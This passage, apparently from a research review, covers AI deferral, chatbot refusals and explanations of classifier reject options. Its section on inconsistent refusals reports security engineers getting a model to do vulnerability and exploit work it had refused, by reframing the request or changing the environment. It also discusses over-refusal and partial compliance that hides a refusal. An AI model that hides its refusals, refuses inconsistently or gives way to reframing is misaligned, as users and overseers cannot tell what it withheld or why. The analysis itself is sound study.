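An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether each of 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI model had deferred on all 80 because its score for each fell in a middle range where people were more likely than the model to be right. The participants did not know that it had deferred on every photograph. Each photograph came with no information about the AI, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's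 prediction, or both the notice and the prediction.

People were right 60.4% of the time when they saw the notice and 57.4% when they did not. They were most accurate, at 61.9%, when they saw the notice but not the model's prediction. Seeing the prediction lowered accuracy, mainly because people followed it when it was wrong. On photographs the model had misclassified, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

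Bondi and colleagues think that people took the notice as a sign that the photograph was difficult, and so concentrated harder. The deferred photographs were indeed much harder than usual, since individual volunteers had given the right label about 96% of the time on the wider collection. But the researchers did not measure how long people spent on each photograph, and they recommend doing so to find out why the notice helped.

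The clinicians also seem to have taken deferral as a sign of difficulty. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the difficulty of the cases at 1.17 on average without AI, 1.20 with the inaccurate predictions and 1.27 with deferral. This did not make them more accurate. Perhaps extra effort helps more with a photograph, where a second look may reveal a distant animal, than with a patient whose test results fit two diseases.

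Jabbour and colleagues attribute the main difference to the number of predictions. The wildlife task had one question per photograph, so the model answered either fully or not at all. The clinicians got part of an answer and had to work out what the missing part meant. The availability explanation fits this difference well, because a person looking at a photograph has no neighbouring predictions to distract them.

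The experiments also used different baselines. Bondi and colleagues introduced the AI model at the start and mixed photographs with and without the notice, so their comparison isolates the effect of the notice. Jabbour and colleagues compared cases where the AI deferred with cases that clinicians had seen before the AI appeared, so their result combines the effect of the message with the effect of working alongside a tool at all.

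Finally, overall accuracy doesn't show whether the types of error have changed. In a set of 100 photographs with animals and 100 without, a notice might make people miss 5 more animals but report 11 fewer animals that aren't there. They would then make 6 fewer errors, and accuracy would rise by 3 points. The main results of the wildlife experiment give only overall accuracy, so a rise in missed animals could have gone unnoticed. Such a rise would make the two experiments more alike than they look.

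Bondi and colleagues doubt that the benefit of the notice would carry over to other data, tasks or levels of expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same test, and both did better with the notice, but two people are too few to show whether specialists benefit in general. Designers should therefore test the message on the people who will use the system and count each type of error separately.

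### Refusals in conversation

A chatbot's refusal differs from a deferral because the user usually can't complete the task alone. Research on these refusals has mostly measured how people feel about them.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 American participants rate eight exchanges each with a chatbot, which gave 3,840 ratings of a request and its reply. The requests were neutral in wording, and the researchers assigned each participant a motive. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to turn the jokes against a particular group. The reply took one of five forms:

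| Reply | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without giving a reason |
| Refusal with explanation | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information with no usable detail and does not mention declining |
| Full compliance | Answers the request |

Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive. Direct refusals got the worst ratings, especially for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did. Refusals with an explanation and refusals with a redirection fell between these two, with explanations rated slightly higher, particularly for transparency.

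The best predictor of a rating was how well the reply matched what the participant expected. The assigned motive made almost no difference on its own, but participants with a malicious motive rated refusals more negatively than those with a harmless one, even though refusal was justified only for the malicious motive. The form of the reply also strongly predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, after the researchers allowed for motive. So a user's complaint that a refusal was unreasonable is weak evidence that it was. The participants were playing a role for a few minutes, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether they stayed in it. Someone who really wanted to do harm, or who urgently needed help, might react differently.

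The study did not measure whether people understood why the chatbot had declined. Participants rated how open it seemed about its decision, but a false explanation can seem just as open as a true one. To measure understanding, researchers would have to show participants replies with known causes, such as a policy, missing knowledge or an external filter, and ask them to identify the cause. The 2009 experiment on "why" and "why not" explanations tested understanding in roughly this way, but for a simple decision tree.

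Users may even prefer refusals that are harder to recognize. Partial compliance was the most popular way to decline, and by definition it contains no statement that the chatbot is declining. Zheng and colleagues describe it as creating an illusion of compliance. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and gets a paragraph about opening windows and reading labels. They may conclude that the model knows nothing more specific, or that they phrased the question badly. If a safety policy caused the vague answer, both conclusions are wrong, and the user has no reason to look for another explanation. A flat "I can't answer that" is more annoying, but the user knows they did not get an answer.

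Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models of the time seldom used partial compliance and more often declined in other ways. They also tested six reward models, which score possible replies and whose scores developers use in training. These often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of declining. Zheng and colleagues want developers to use partial compliance more, since users prefer it and it withholds the dangerous details. Their case is good if the aim is to keep users content. If users also need to know why they didn't get an answer, a refusal with a short, accurate explanation looks better, though it is somewhat less popular.

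### Complaints about inconsistent refusals

Outside experiments, people usually use the same system for months and notice when it refuses one request but answers a similar one. In 2026, many of the complaints about refusals came from security researchers, who look for flaws in software so that its owners can fix them. Their requests often resemble an attacker's.

The most detailed first-hand account is Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview to search more than fifty of its own code repositories for flaws. The model refused to do vulnerability research on one project, then agreed to do the same research on the same code after a change to the project's environment that was unrelated to the code. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs, then refused to write a program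 showing that an attacker could exploit them. It gave a different answer when the engineers framed the request differently. Identical requests could also produce different results from one run to the next.

Cloudflare knew more about the model it was using than most users do. This version of Mythos Preview lacked the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI add to their generally available models, so the refusals probably came from the model itself. Ordinary users also have to consider whether a separate safeguard caused a refusal. Even so, Cloudflare's engineers could not tell what had made the model change its behaviour.

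The change to the environment may have had no effect. A model's replies vary by chance, so it can refuse a request and later agree to it even if nothing has changed, and anyone who changed something between the two attempts would be tempted to credit the change. To find out whether the change mattered, the engineers would have to run the request many times in both environments and compare the refusal rates. Cloudflare's account does not include these rates, but the company acknowledges that chance plays a part and concludes that the model's own refusals are too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety barrier.

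Other accounts are less direct. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report credited to the site noworries.news, describes complaints from security professionals whom AI companies had already verified. Verification gives them access to models that refuse less often, but they said the same request might get a detailed answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on another. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said this is a serious problem because researchers can hardly confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Some teams had responded by switching to open models they could run on their own computers.

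The shortened answers are probably the hardest of these to interpret. A researcher who gets a refusal knows that something is missing, but one who gets a short analysis may take it as complete and conclude that the software has no further problems.

Models can also be inconsistent about requests they should clearly refuse. *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »* (Guillaud, 2026) summarises an October 2026 article by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel in *MIT Technology Review*. The article describes how Ryan McBain, a psychologist and health policy researcher, repeatedly asked a leading model the same sensitive questions about suicide. The model usually refused but occasionally answered. If a model refuses such a question 95% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in twenty attempts is 64%. Someone who asked only once would therefore think that the model had a firm rule or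 no rule at all, depending on which response they happened to get.

These accounts show that inconsistent refusals occur, but not how often, because people write about the refusals that surprise them and seldom mention the ones they expected. Some apparent inconsistency may also come from changes the user cannot see, such as a new model version or an adjusted filter. This is especially likely when the attempts are days apart, as in the complaints InternetUA reported.

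Hidden safeguards give users another reason for suspicion. In June 2026, according to a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel, The Verge reported that Anthropic had apologised for hidden guardrails that throttled some researchers' use of its model Claude Fable 5, and had promised to be more transparent. Feedbagel also carried a complaint that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. A researcher can learn to predict a crude rule like that and work around it. Hidden restrictions make answers harder to interpret, because a user who knows that they have existed may wonder whether any disappointing answer is a mistake or deliberate.

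*When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, presents a method called Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. It treats a triggered guardrail as a possible sign of a flaw that defenders can act on. How much defenders can learn from a refusal depends on how often the same guardrail reacts to sound code. Suppose 10% of a company's files contain a serious flaw, and a model declines to analyse 60% of the flawed files and 20% of the sound ones. A refusal then raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 25%. Defenders could use this to decide which files to inspect first, but three quarters of the refused files would have no serious flaw.

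## Explaining why a classifier declined to classify

A classifier with a reject option is a simpler case than a chatbot or a hidden safeguard, because its developers can write down the exact rule that makes it decline, usually a threshold on its certainty. Researchers have adapted most standard explanation methods to such rules. Some of the resulting explanations are provably correct, but these can be too long to read, and shorter explanations can leave out what caused the rejection.

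### Setting the threshold

The developer first has to decide how much certainty is enough. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, use a criterion that C. K. Chow published in 1970, which treats this as a question of cost. The best threshold is the one that minimises

$$E + w \cdot R$$

where *E* is the share of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly, *R* is the share it rejects, and *w* is the cost of a rejection if a wrong label costs 1.

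Suppose a classifier labels 100 inputs and gets 10 wrong, for a loss of 0.10. If it rejected the 20 inputs it was least certain about, it would make only 3 errors on the rest. If each rejection counts *w* times as much as an error, and *w* is 0.24, the loss would fall to 0.03 + 0.24 × 0.20, or 0.078. Rejecting 40 inputs to get down to 1 error would bring the loss to 0.106, which is worse than rejecting none. With *w* at 0.5, rejecting even the first 20 would raise the loss to 0.13.

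The same reasoning applies to a single input. If the classifier's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and rejecting has a loss of *w*. Rejecting therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is below 1 − *w*. *Classification with Reject Option* calls this threshold rule Chow's rule. At a *w* of 0.24, the threshold is 0.76. The rule needs accurate probabilities, but many classifiers produce only a rough score. Their developers can instead test thresholds on training data, or plot an error-reject curve, which gives the error rate at each rejection rate, and pick a point on it.

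Fernandes and Rocha trained a simple classifier on ten public datasets and used a *w* of 0.24 for nine of them. Four of the nine show how differently the same cost can turn out:

| Dataset | Share rejected | Accuracy with no rejections | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima Indians (diabetes) | 1.3% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Breast Cancer | 19.9% | 93.6% | 98.5% |
| Heart Disease | 42.2% | 85.6% | 96.2% |
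| Spambase (email) | 68.2% | 62.3% | 95.0% |

The spam classifier declines more than two thirds of its messages. Much of the reason it declines any particular one is that the classifier is weak and its developers set a low penalty for declining. Explanations based only on the input's features leave this out because they treat the threshold for declining as fixed.

### Counterfactuals that point both ways

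Imagine a screening program that combines two test results, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 2, into a score:

$$s = 2a + b - 3$$

The program reports "disease" if *s* is above 1 and "no disease" if *s* is below −1. It returns no decision if *s* is from −1 to 1, and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. A patient with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 has *s* = 0, so the program declines.

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would have ended the rejection. Raising *a* by just over 0.5 takes the score above 1, and the program reports "disease", while lowering it by the same amount takes the score below −1, and the program reports "no disease". Changing *b* alone cannot end the rejection, because even setting it to 0 or 2 only brings the score to −1 or 1. So this patient has two equally good counterfactuals with opposite diagnoses. Someone who sees only one may take it as a hint about whether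 the patient has the disease.

The closest counterfactual sometimes does hint at the diagnosis. If *a* is 1.1, the score is 0.2, and the shortest way out of the range where the classifier declines is upwards. A program that returns only the closest counterfactual would then reveal that the classifier was closer to predicting "disease". This matters in settings like the clinician experiment, where the deferral message was supposed to carry no information about the diagnosis.

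Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, worked out how to compute such counterfactuals for a type of classifier that stores a few typical examples of each class, called prototypes. A new input gets the label of the nearest prototype. The method takes the rejected input *x*, the prototypes, the certainty measure *r* and the threshold θ, and looks for the closest input *x*′ that the classifier would accept:

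$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad r(x') \ge \theta$$

The distance here is the sum of the changes to all features, which favours explanations that alter only a few of them. In the screening example, changing *a* by one point moves the score twice as far as changing *b* by one point, so the smallest change alters only *a*. For the prototype classifier, the program breaks the search into easier problems, typically one for each prototype that the altered input might be closest to. It solves each one and keeps the result with the smallest change.

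Artelt and colleagues tried three certainty measures. One, relative similarity, compares the squared distance to the nearest prototype, *d*₊, with the squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class, *d*₋:

$$r(x) = \frac{d_- - d_+}{d_- + d_+}$$

If the distances are 4 and 6, *r* is 0.2, but if they are 100 and 102, it is about 0.01. An input can therefore score low because it lies between two classes or because it is far from everything the classifier has seen, so a low score doesn't distinguish ambiguity from novelty. The other two measures are the distance to the boundary between classes and the estimated probability of the most likely class.

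To check whether the explanations found real causes, the researchers added random noise to 30% of the features in their test data. They kept the inputs that the classifier rejected only after this change, and counted how many of the noisy features each counterfactual included. They used four datasets, one on wine and three medical. The table gives results for two of them, along with the average number of features the counterfactuals changed for ordinary rejected inputs.

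| Certainty measure | Features changed, wine (of 13) | Noisy features found, wine | Features changed, breast cancer (of 30) | Noisy features found, breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative similarity | 5.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 99% |
| Distance to boundary | 2.8 | 72% | 4.2 | 45% |
| Class probability | 12.7 | 100% | 26.0 | 100% |

The shortest explanations, based on distance to the boundary, missed the most causes. Explanations based on class probability found every cause but changed nearly every feature. Those based on relative similarity did best, finding all or almost all of the causes while changing fewer than half of the features on average. Artelt and colleagues also tested a crude baseline that picks the nearest accepted example from the training data. It found all the noisy features in every test because it changed all or most features. Finding many causes therefore means little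 unless the explanation is also short. The researchers describe their counterfactuals as consistently sparse, meaning that they change few features, but this is hard to reconcile with the results for class probability. On a dataset for detecting trisomy 21, those counterfactuals changed 12.6 of 18 features on average, more than the baseline's 11.

Artelt and colleagues suggest that the method misses causes because it looks for the sparsest explanation. This seems right, since the easiest way to reverse a rejection need not involve what caused it. In the screening program, suppose a patient's true results are *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1.8, which give a score of 1.2 and a report of "disease". A clerk mistypes *b* as 0.8, the score drops to 0.2, and the program declines. The closest counterfactual raises *a* by just over 0.4. That change would reverse the rejection, but it doesn't mention *b*, where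 the mistake was.

### Explanations that guarantee the rejection

Another kind of explanation describes what could change without ending the rejection. In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) proposed giving a varied set of *semifactuals*, statements such as "even if *b* were 2, the program would still decline". Each semifactual covers one altered input, whereas an abductive explanation identifies a set of features whose values guarantee the rejection whatever values the other features take.

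For the patient with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the abductive explanation is "*a* = 1". With *a* at 1, the score is *b* − 1, which stays between −1 and 1 for every possible *b*. If *b* is fixed at 1 instead, the score is 2*a* − 2, which can range from −2 to 2, so *b* = 1 alone does not guarantee that the classifier declines.

Fernandes and Rocha compute these explanations for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the screening program does. Their method, MINABRO, takes the weights, the two thresholds, the range of each feature and the rejected input. It starts by letting every feature vary, which in the example allows any score from −3 to 3. Fixing *a* at its actual value narrows this range by 2 at each end, and fixing *b* narrows it by 1. The program uses a variable *z* for each feature, equal to 1 if the explanation includes that feature and 0 if not, and makes the sum of these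 variables as small as possible subject to two conditions:

$$3 - 2z_a - z_b \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -3 + 2z_a + z_b \ge -1$$

Both conditions reduce to 2*z*ₐ + *z*_b ≥ 2, and the smallest solution includes only *a*.

MINABRO guarantees the shortest possible explanation. An earlier method, which Fernandes and Rocha call AbLinRO, guarantees only that no feature in the explanation is redundant. If *p* alone guarantees a rejection, and *q* and *r* together also guarantee it, AbLinRO may return *q* and *r* instead of *p*. Finding the shortest explanation is harder in theory, but MINABRO was faster in practice because it solves a single problem, while AbLinRO solves one for each feature. On nine of the ten datasets, MINABRO explained a rejection in under 6 milliseconds on average. On the tenth, images of handwritten threes and eights, it took 0.17 seconds and AbLinRO took 65 seconds.

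The explanations themselves are often long:

| Dataset | Features available | Average explanation of a label | Average explanation of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Pima Indians | 8 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Spambase | 57 | 28.2 | 44.0 |
| Covertype (forest) | 54 | 20.1 | 43.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 253 | 533 |

Rejections needed longer explanations than labels on seven of the ten datasets. Fernandes and Rocha think this is probably because an explanation of a rejection has to keep the score between two thresholds, rather than just on one side of a single threshold.

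The width of the rejection zone also affects how long an explanation must be. If the screening program declined only between −0.1 and 0.1, fixing *a* would no longer be enough, and the explanation would need both test results. The diabetes classifier has the narrowest zone of the ten, and the shortest explanation for each patient it rejected was the patient's entire record. A developer who narrows the zone to reduce rejections may therefore make the remaining ones harder to explain.

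For one rejected digit pictured in the paper, the explanation consists of 417 of the 784 pixels, some of them outside the pen stroke. It correctly describes how the classifier works, but a person would not learn from it what is wrong with the digit. Fernandes and Rocha plausibly argue that shorter explanations are easier for experts to inspect, but they did not test this on anyone.

On the heart disease data, MINABRO's explanations of rejections averaged 6.84 features and AbLinRO's averaged 6.61. This is puzzling because MINABRO always finds the shortest explanation, so its average cannot be higher for the same patients. Either the averages cover different patients or there is an error somewhere.

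Fernandes and Rocha also ran Anchors, a popular method that searches for a simple if-then rule by testing random variations of the input. Anchors gave much shorter explanations, but with no guarantee. Its rules for the rejected digits contained no features, so they explained nothing. The researchers attribute such empty rules partly to the difficulty of sampling images with hundreds of pixels.

### Explaining a rule from outside

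The methods above all use the formula behind the rejection. Artelt and colleagues, whose paper supplied the earlier mail-filter example, tried to do without it. Like LIME, their method tests many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results, here a decision tree that predicts whether the system will decline. The explanation is either a list of the tree's most important features or a counterfactual computed from the tree.

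What the tree learns depends on how far the new inputs are from the original. If they keep *a* and *b* within 0.3 of 1, the screening program's score stays between −0.9 and 0.9, so the program declines every time and the tree learns nothing about which test matters. With a wider range, the tree might learn to predict that the program will decline whenever *a* is between 0.5 and 1.5. That fits the original patient, but a patient with *a* = 1.3 and *b* = 1.8 scores 1.4 and gets a diagnosis. *Even if* criticises the approach because a local approximation may not capture everything the system does.

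The researchers tested the method on three common types of classifier, each with a reject rule based on *conformal prediction*, which compares a new input with past examples whose labels are known. For each possible label, it calculates roughly what share of those examples fit their own labels no better than the new input fits the label being considered. If the share is 3% for "disease" and 12% for "no disease", the input's *credibility* is the higher figure, 12%. The system declines to classify an input whose credibility is below the threshold.

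The experiments used the same four datasets and the same added-noise test as the prototype study. The lists of important features included between 18% and 58% of the noisy features, depending on the dataset and classifier, and the counterfactuals included between 4% and 50%. The counterfactuals changed only about one feature on average, so they could hardly have included more. In one case the average was 0.52, so some explanations contained no features. This would happen if the system had also rejected every nearby input.

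More seriously, the tree did not always reject the input whose rejection it was supposed to explain. For one classifier on a liver disease dataset, the tree also rejected the input in only 31% of cases. In the other 69%, the explanation came from a model that would have classified the patient. Agreement was 78% or higher for most other combinations, so a user would at least need to know the agreement rate before relying on the explanation.

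### Dividing up the uncertainty

More recent work mostly explains the classifier's uncertainty, which a reject rule compares with its threshold. *Uncertainty attribution* assigns each feature a share of the uncertainty, much as feature attribution assigns it a share of the credit for a label. The two attributions can differ. For example, a patient with *a* = 1.6 and *b* = 0.4 has a score of 0.6, so the program declines. The high *a* counts most towards "disease", but the low *b* keeps the score under 1. If *b* had been 1, the program would have reported "disease".

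Many of these methods use *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. They reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that each feature makes. Suppose the program's certainty is the absolute value of *s*, and an unrevealed test counts as 1. Revealing *a* first raises the certainty from 0 to 1.2, and revealing *b* then lowers it to 0.6. In the other order, *b* raises the certainty from 0 to 0.6, and *a* leaves it there while reversing the sign of *s*. On average *a* contributes 0.6 and *b* contributes 0, even though a more typical *b* would have ended the rejection. The result also depends on which quantity the method divides among the features. According to *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), existing Shapley methods divide up prediction errors, the width of prediction intervals or the variance of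 predictions, and each captures a different aspect of uncertainty.

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, build the attribution into the uncertainty measure. Their system, egRUE, compresses each input into a few numbers, which it uses to predict a label and to try to reconstruct the input. A large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unlike the training data. To calculate the uncertainty, the system multiplies each feature's error by that feature's importance for the prediction and adds up the results. A feature with an error of 0.4 and an importance of 0.75 contributes 0.3, while one with an error of 0.1 and an importance of 0.25 contributes 0.025.

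In one example, a lung cancer model wrongly predicted cancer in a 71-year-old man with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist commented that it was not enough to know whether the man smoked and that one would need to know how much. This is the most useful kind of explanation for a rejection because it suggests what information to collect next.

On four medical datasets, egRUE's uncertainty scores separated wrong predictions from right ones at least as well as those of seven established methods. Wang and colleagues also tested the explanations on five medical experts, who each looked at nine images of blood cells. The experts saw the model's label and uncertainty score, said how far they agreed with the label, and then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty. Before seeing the explanations, they agreed with a wrong label in 12 of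 30 responses. The explanations tended to raise their confidence when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong and uncertain.

When the model was wrong but fairly certain, the effect was mixed. In four responses, the explanation made an expert more confident in a wrong label, and each time the expert said they had doubts about the same parts of the image that made the model uncertain. Wang and colleagues use this to explain the mixed result more fully, but it also shows that a sensible-looking account of the model's uncertainty can make its errors more convincing. A reject option would not have caught these cases either, because the uncertainty was low.

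The study had only five participants, which is too few to settle much. It also did not test how people understand a rejection, because the model always gave them a label. Artelt and colleagues say in both of their 2022 studies that a user study is still necessary.

Uncertainty attributions can also be unstable. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on wine-quality data and handwritten digits. The researchers ran a neural network many times with random parts switched off, explained each prediction, and measured how much each feature's contribution varied. They then repeated the process on the same inputs with different random seeds. On the wine data, gradient-based methods ranked the features almost identically each time, with correlations of about 0.97. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that rely on random sampling, had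 correlations of about 0.01 and 0.12, so their rankings were nearly unrelated between runs. The researchers expected this instability because sampling violates an assumption of their approach, and they included SHAP and LIME to check that their tests would detect it.

In another test, Schiller and colleagues gave one feature an extreme value, which should move it up the ranking of sources of uncertainty. On the wine data, the feature moved up for the gradient methods. On the digits, where they inverted patches of the image, the altered pixels moved down for every method they tried. They conclude that no single measure is enough to judge an attribution. Someone who wants to explain a rejection this way should at least run the method twice and check whether the result changes.

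### Rejections with a built-in reason

A developer can also design the reject rule so that each rejection comes with its reason. *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (Kronenberger and Haselhoff, 2020) does this for German traffic signs. The network predicts the type of sign and, separately, its attributes, which are its colours, shape, digits and symbols. A list of conditions links the attributes to the sign types. For instance, a sign with an 80 km/h limit must have an 8, and a bicycle symbol is enough to identify a bicycle lane. The system declines if a necessary attribute is missing or if the attributes point to two different signs. In one example, it declined because it predicted "speed limit 80" but found no 8. In another, it declined because it found both a bicycle and the symbol for an uneven road.

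Across five versions of the network, the system rejected 10% to 15% of the signs, and its accuracy on the rest was between 95.3% and 99.4%. Rejecting 11.7% of the signs raised the best version's accuracy from 98.0% to 99.4%. But the networks got only 85% to 90% of the attributes right, so when the system gives a missing 8 as its reason for declining, the 8 may be visible to a driver. The reason is still faithful, because the failure to detect the 8 did cause the rejection, but it describes the network's reading of the sign, which may be wrong.

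Conformal prediction can provide a simpler built-in reason for declining to classify. *Classification with Reject Option* describes a system for two classes that keeps every label whose score is above a chosen error rate ε. If exactly one label remains, the system returns it. If both remain, the input is ambiguous, and if neither remains, the input is unlike the past examples. The system uses a different reject symbol for each case, so the user can tell which problem occurred.

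Even an accurate reason code still depends partly on ε. For the patient whose input scored 3% for "disease" and 12% for "no disease", an ε of 2% leaves both labels, so the system reports ambiguity. At 5%, only "no disease" remains, and the system gives that answer. At 20%, no label remains, and the system reports novelty.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents IFAC, a classifier that declines when its prediction looks unfair as well as when it is uncertain. IFAC first checks whether a person belongs to a group that the classifier seems to treat worse, such as black women in their thirties who work in management. It then compares the person with the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. If the share with a good outcome is more than 30 percentage points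 higher among the ten in the reference group, IFAC marks the prediction as unfair.

The reviewer sees the rule and the similar cases. Lenders and colleagues describe two women for whom the classifier had predicted a low income, and whose cases a certainty score could not have separated. A reviewer might keep the prediction for the first woman, because many of the men similar to her had more education and worked longer hours. A reviewer might overturn it for the second, because the men similar to her had the same education and hours as she did.

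With rejections limited to about 20% of cases, IFAC was somewhat less accurate than a classifier that declined only when uncertain (80% against 83% on the income data, with one type of model). But it halved the largest gap between groups in the rate of wrongly predicted low incomes, from about 40 percentage points to 20. The researchers left user studies to future work. IFAC gives readable reasons only for the rejections it makes because of unfairness. If a prediction is both unfair and uncertain, IFAC reverses it and returns the result as an ordinary answer, so someone who sees only the answers would not know about the reversal.

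Systems that learn when to defer are even harder to interpret, because the reason for deferring may lie with the person who receives the case. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to recognise readable concepts, such as "red" or "round", and to predict the final label from these alone. The model can defer to a human on a concept or on the label. Because the final step uses only the concepts, they can also be used to explain why it deferred. The training goal counts the model's errors, the human's errors and a fixed penalty for each deferral.

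Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a deferral carries a penalty of 0.1. If the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the expert has a 5% chance, the expected penalty is 0.15 for deferring and 0.2 for answering, so the model should defer. If the expert's chance of error were 15%, the expected penalty for deferring would be 0.25 and the model should answer. The input and the model's certainty are the same in both cases, so an explanation that lists only the concepts in the image would not show why the decision changed. On artificial data, Pugnana and colleagues found that the model tended to defer on everything when the penalty for deferring was below 0.05.

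### What the explainer has to know

These methods differ in how much access they need:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals for prototype classifiers | The prototypes, the certainty formula and the threshold |
| Shortest abductive explanations | The weights, both thresholds and the range of each feature |
| Uncertainty attribution with egRUE | The network's internal calculations and its training data |
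| Local decision tree | Permission to send many inputs, and a visible mark on each rejection |

The first three depend on the rule because they calculate what would happen to inputs that nobody has submitted. MINABRO can prove that a patient with *a* = 1 will get no decision at any value of *b* only because it has the formula. An outsider who tried a thousand values of *b* would have good evidence but no proof.

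If the rule is simple, an outsider can work out a lot by experiment. Someone who knew that the screening program was linear could keep *b* at 1 and raise *a* until the program answered, at just over 1.5. They could then set *b* to 2 and find that it answers once *a* exceeds 1. These two points fix the line between rejection and "disease". But the method fails if the operator changes the threshold between experiments, since the points then belong to different lines. It also fails if the program shows the same blank screen for a rejection and a fault, because the outsider cannot tell which inputs were rejected.

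This kind of experiment is even harder to run on a chatbot. Chatbot refusals usually have no explicit threshold, and changing one word of a request can change the request's topic, tone and apparent purpose at once, so it is hard to find an equivalent of raising *a* by half a point while *b* stays at 1.

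## The reasons language models give for refusing, and how to check them from outside

Unlike a classifier that outputs a reject symbol, a chatbot that refuses a request often gives a reason, but that reason is hard to rely on. It can be wrong about the request, as when the stated reason is a missing document that the user did attach. It can also be accurate without explaining the refusal, because the model would have refused even if the reason had not applied. Evaluators can look for both problems without access to the model's internals by changing the request and checking whether the refusal changes too.

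### The reasons models give

Li and colleagues collected stated reasons on a large scale. They sent 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories, from violent crime to specialised advice, to 16 models and got 3,200 responses. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%. In another 2%, the researchers received only an error code showing that a safety filter had blocked the request, which left no reason to analyse. The remaining 77% were messages that did not provide what the prompt requested. A language model sorted these messages by the reason they gave:

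| Reason given | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The requested act is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| None | The reply declines without a substantive reason | 23% |
| Policy | The model's rules or guidelines forbid it | 6% |
| Incapacity | The model lacks the access, tools, knowledge or human qualities that the task needs | 1% |

The automatic labels matched human labels for 72 of 77 sampled refusals, so the shares are probably about right. The share for incapacity would be much higher for ordinary requests, since these prompts were all chosen to be harmful.

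Ethics and policy can both be accurate reasons for the same refusal. For example, developers forbid weapons instructions because such instructions are dangerous. Li and colleagues separate the two reasons by whether the reply places responsibility for the refusal on the request ("That could hurt people") or on the developer ("my guidelines don't allow that"). The wording affects how a user takes the refusal, but it reveals little about the cause, because the same training could have produced either sentence.

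The reasons also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Differences in training probably explain this gap, which seems too large to come from the somewhat different sets of prompts the models refused. Li and colleagues suggest that the older models, which often repeated a stock refusal, had cruder safety training. Settings can also change the reasons. When the researchers turned on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the share of refusals without a reason fell from 18% to 9%, and the share with an ethical reason rose from 75% to 83%.

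Developers can also change the reasons separately from the refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the refusals used in safety training into a statement that declines the request and a rationale, and compares models trained on both parts with models trained on only one. Models trained on rationales alone complied more often with requests that look harmful but are not. So the reasons in the training data affect which requests a model later refuses, but this doesn't show that the reason in any particular reply caused that refusal.

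### When evaluators know the right reason

People can argue endlessly about the right reason to refuse a dangerous request. For factual questions, an evaluator can construct a case that has only one right reason. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, did this for models that answer questions from a supplied passage, such as a search result. They started with 100 questions that all the leading models in their study had answered correctly. Language models then altered the question or the passage to introduce one of six flaws:

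| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question mentions a "bat", which could be the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | The passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who the chief executive is, and the passage gives no name |
| False premise | The question asks about a company's "Mars division", which does not exist |
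| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the passage gives two people's salaries |
| Request for an opinion | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the passage gives only their sizes |

Each flaw came in three strengths. The mildest version left the question answerable, so that the test could also detect models that decline too readily. Several language models all had to approve each altered question, and a human expert who checked 180 of them accepted 93%. The model under test could either answer or return a code that named the flaw. If the passage gave two revenue figures and the model returned the code for missing information, it had correctly declined to answer but misidentified the flaw.

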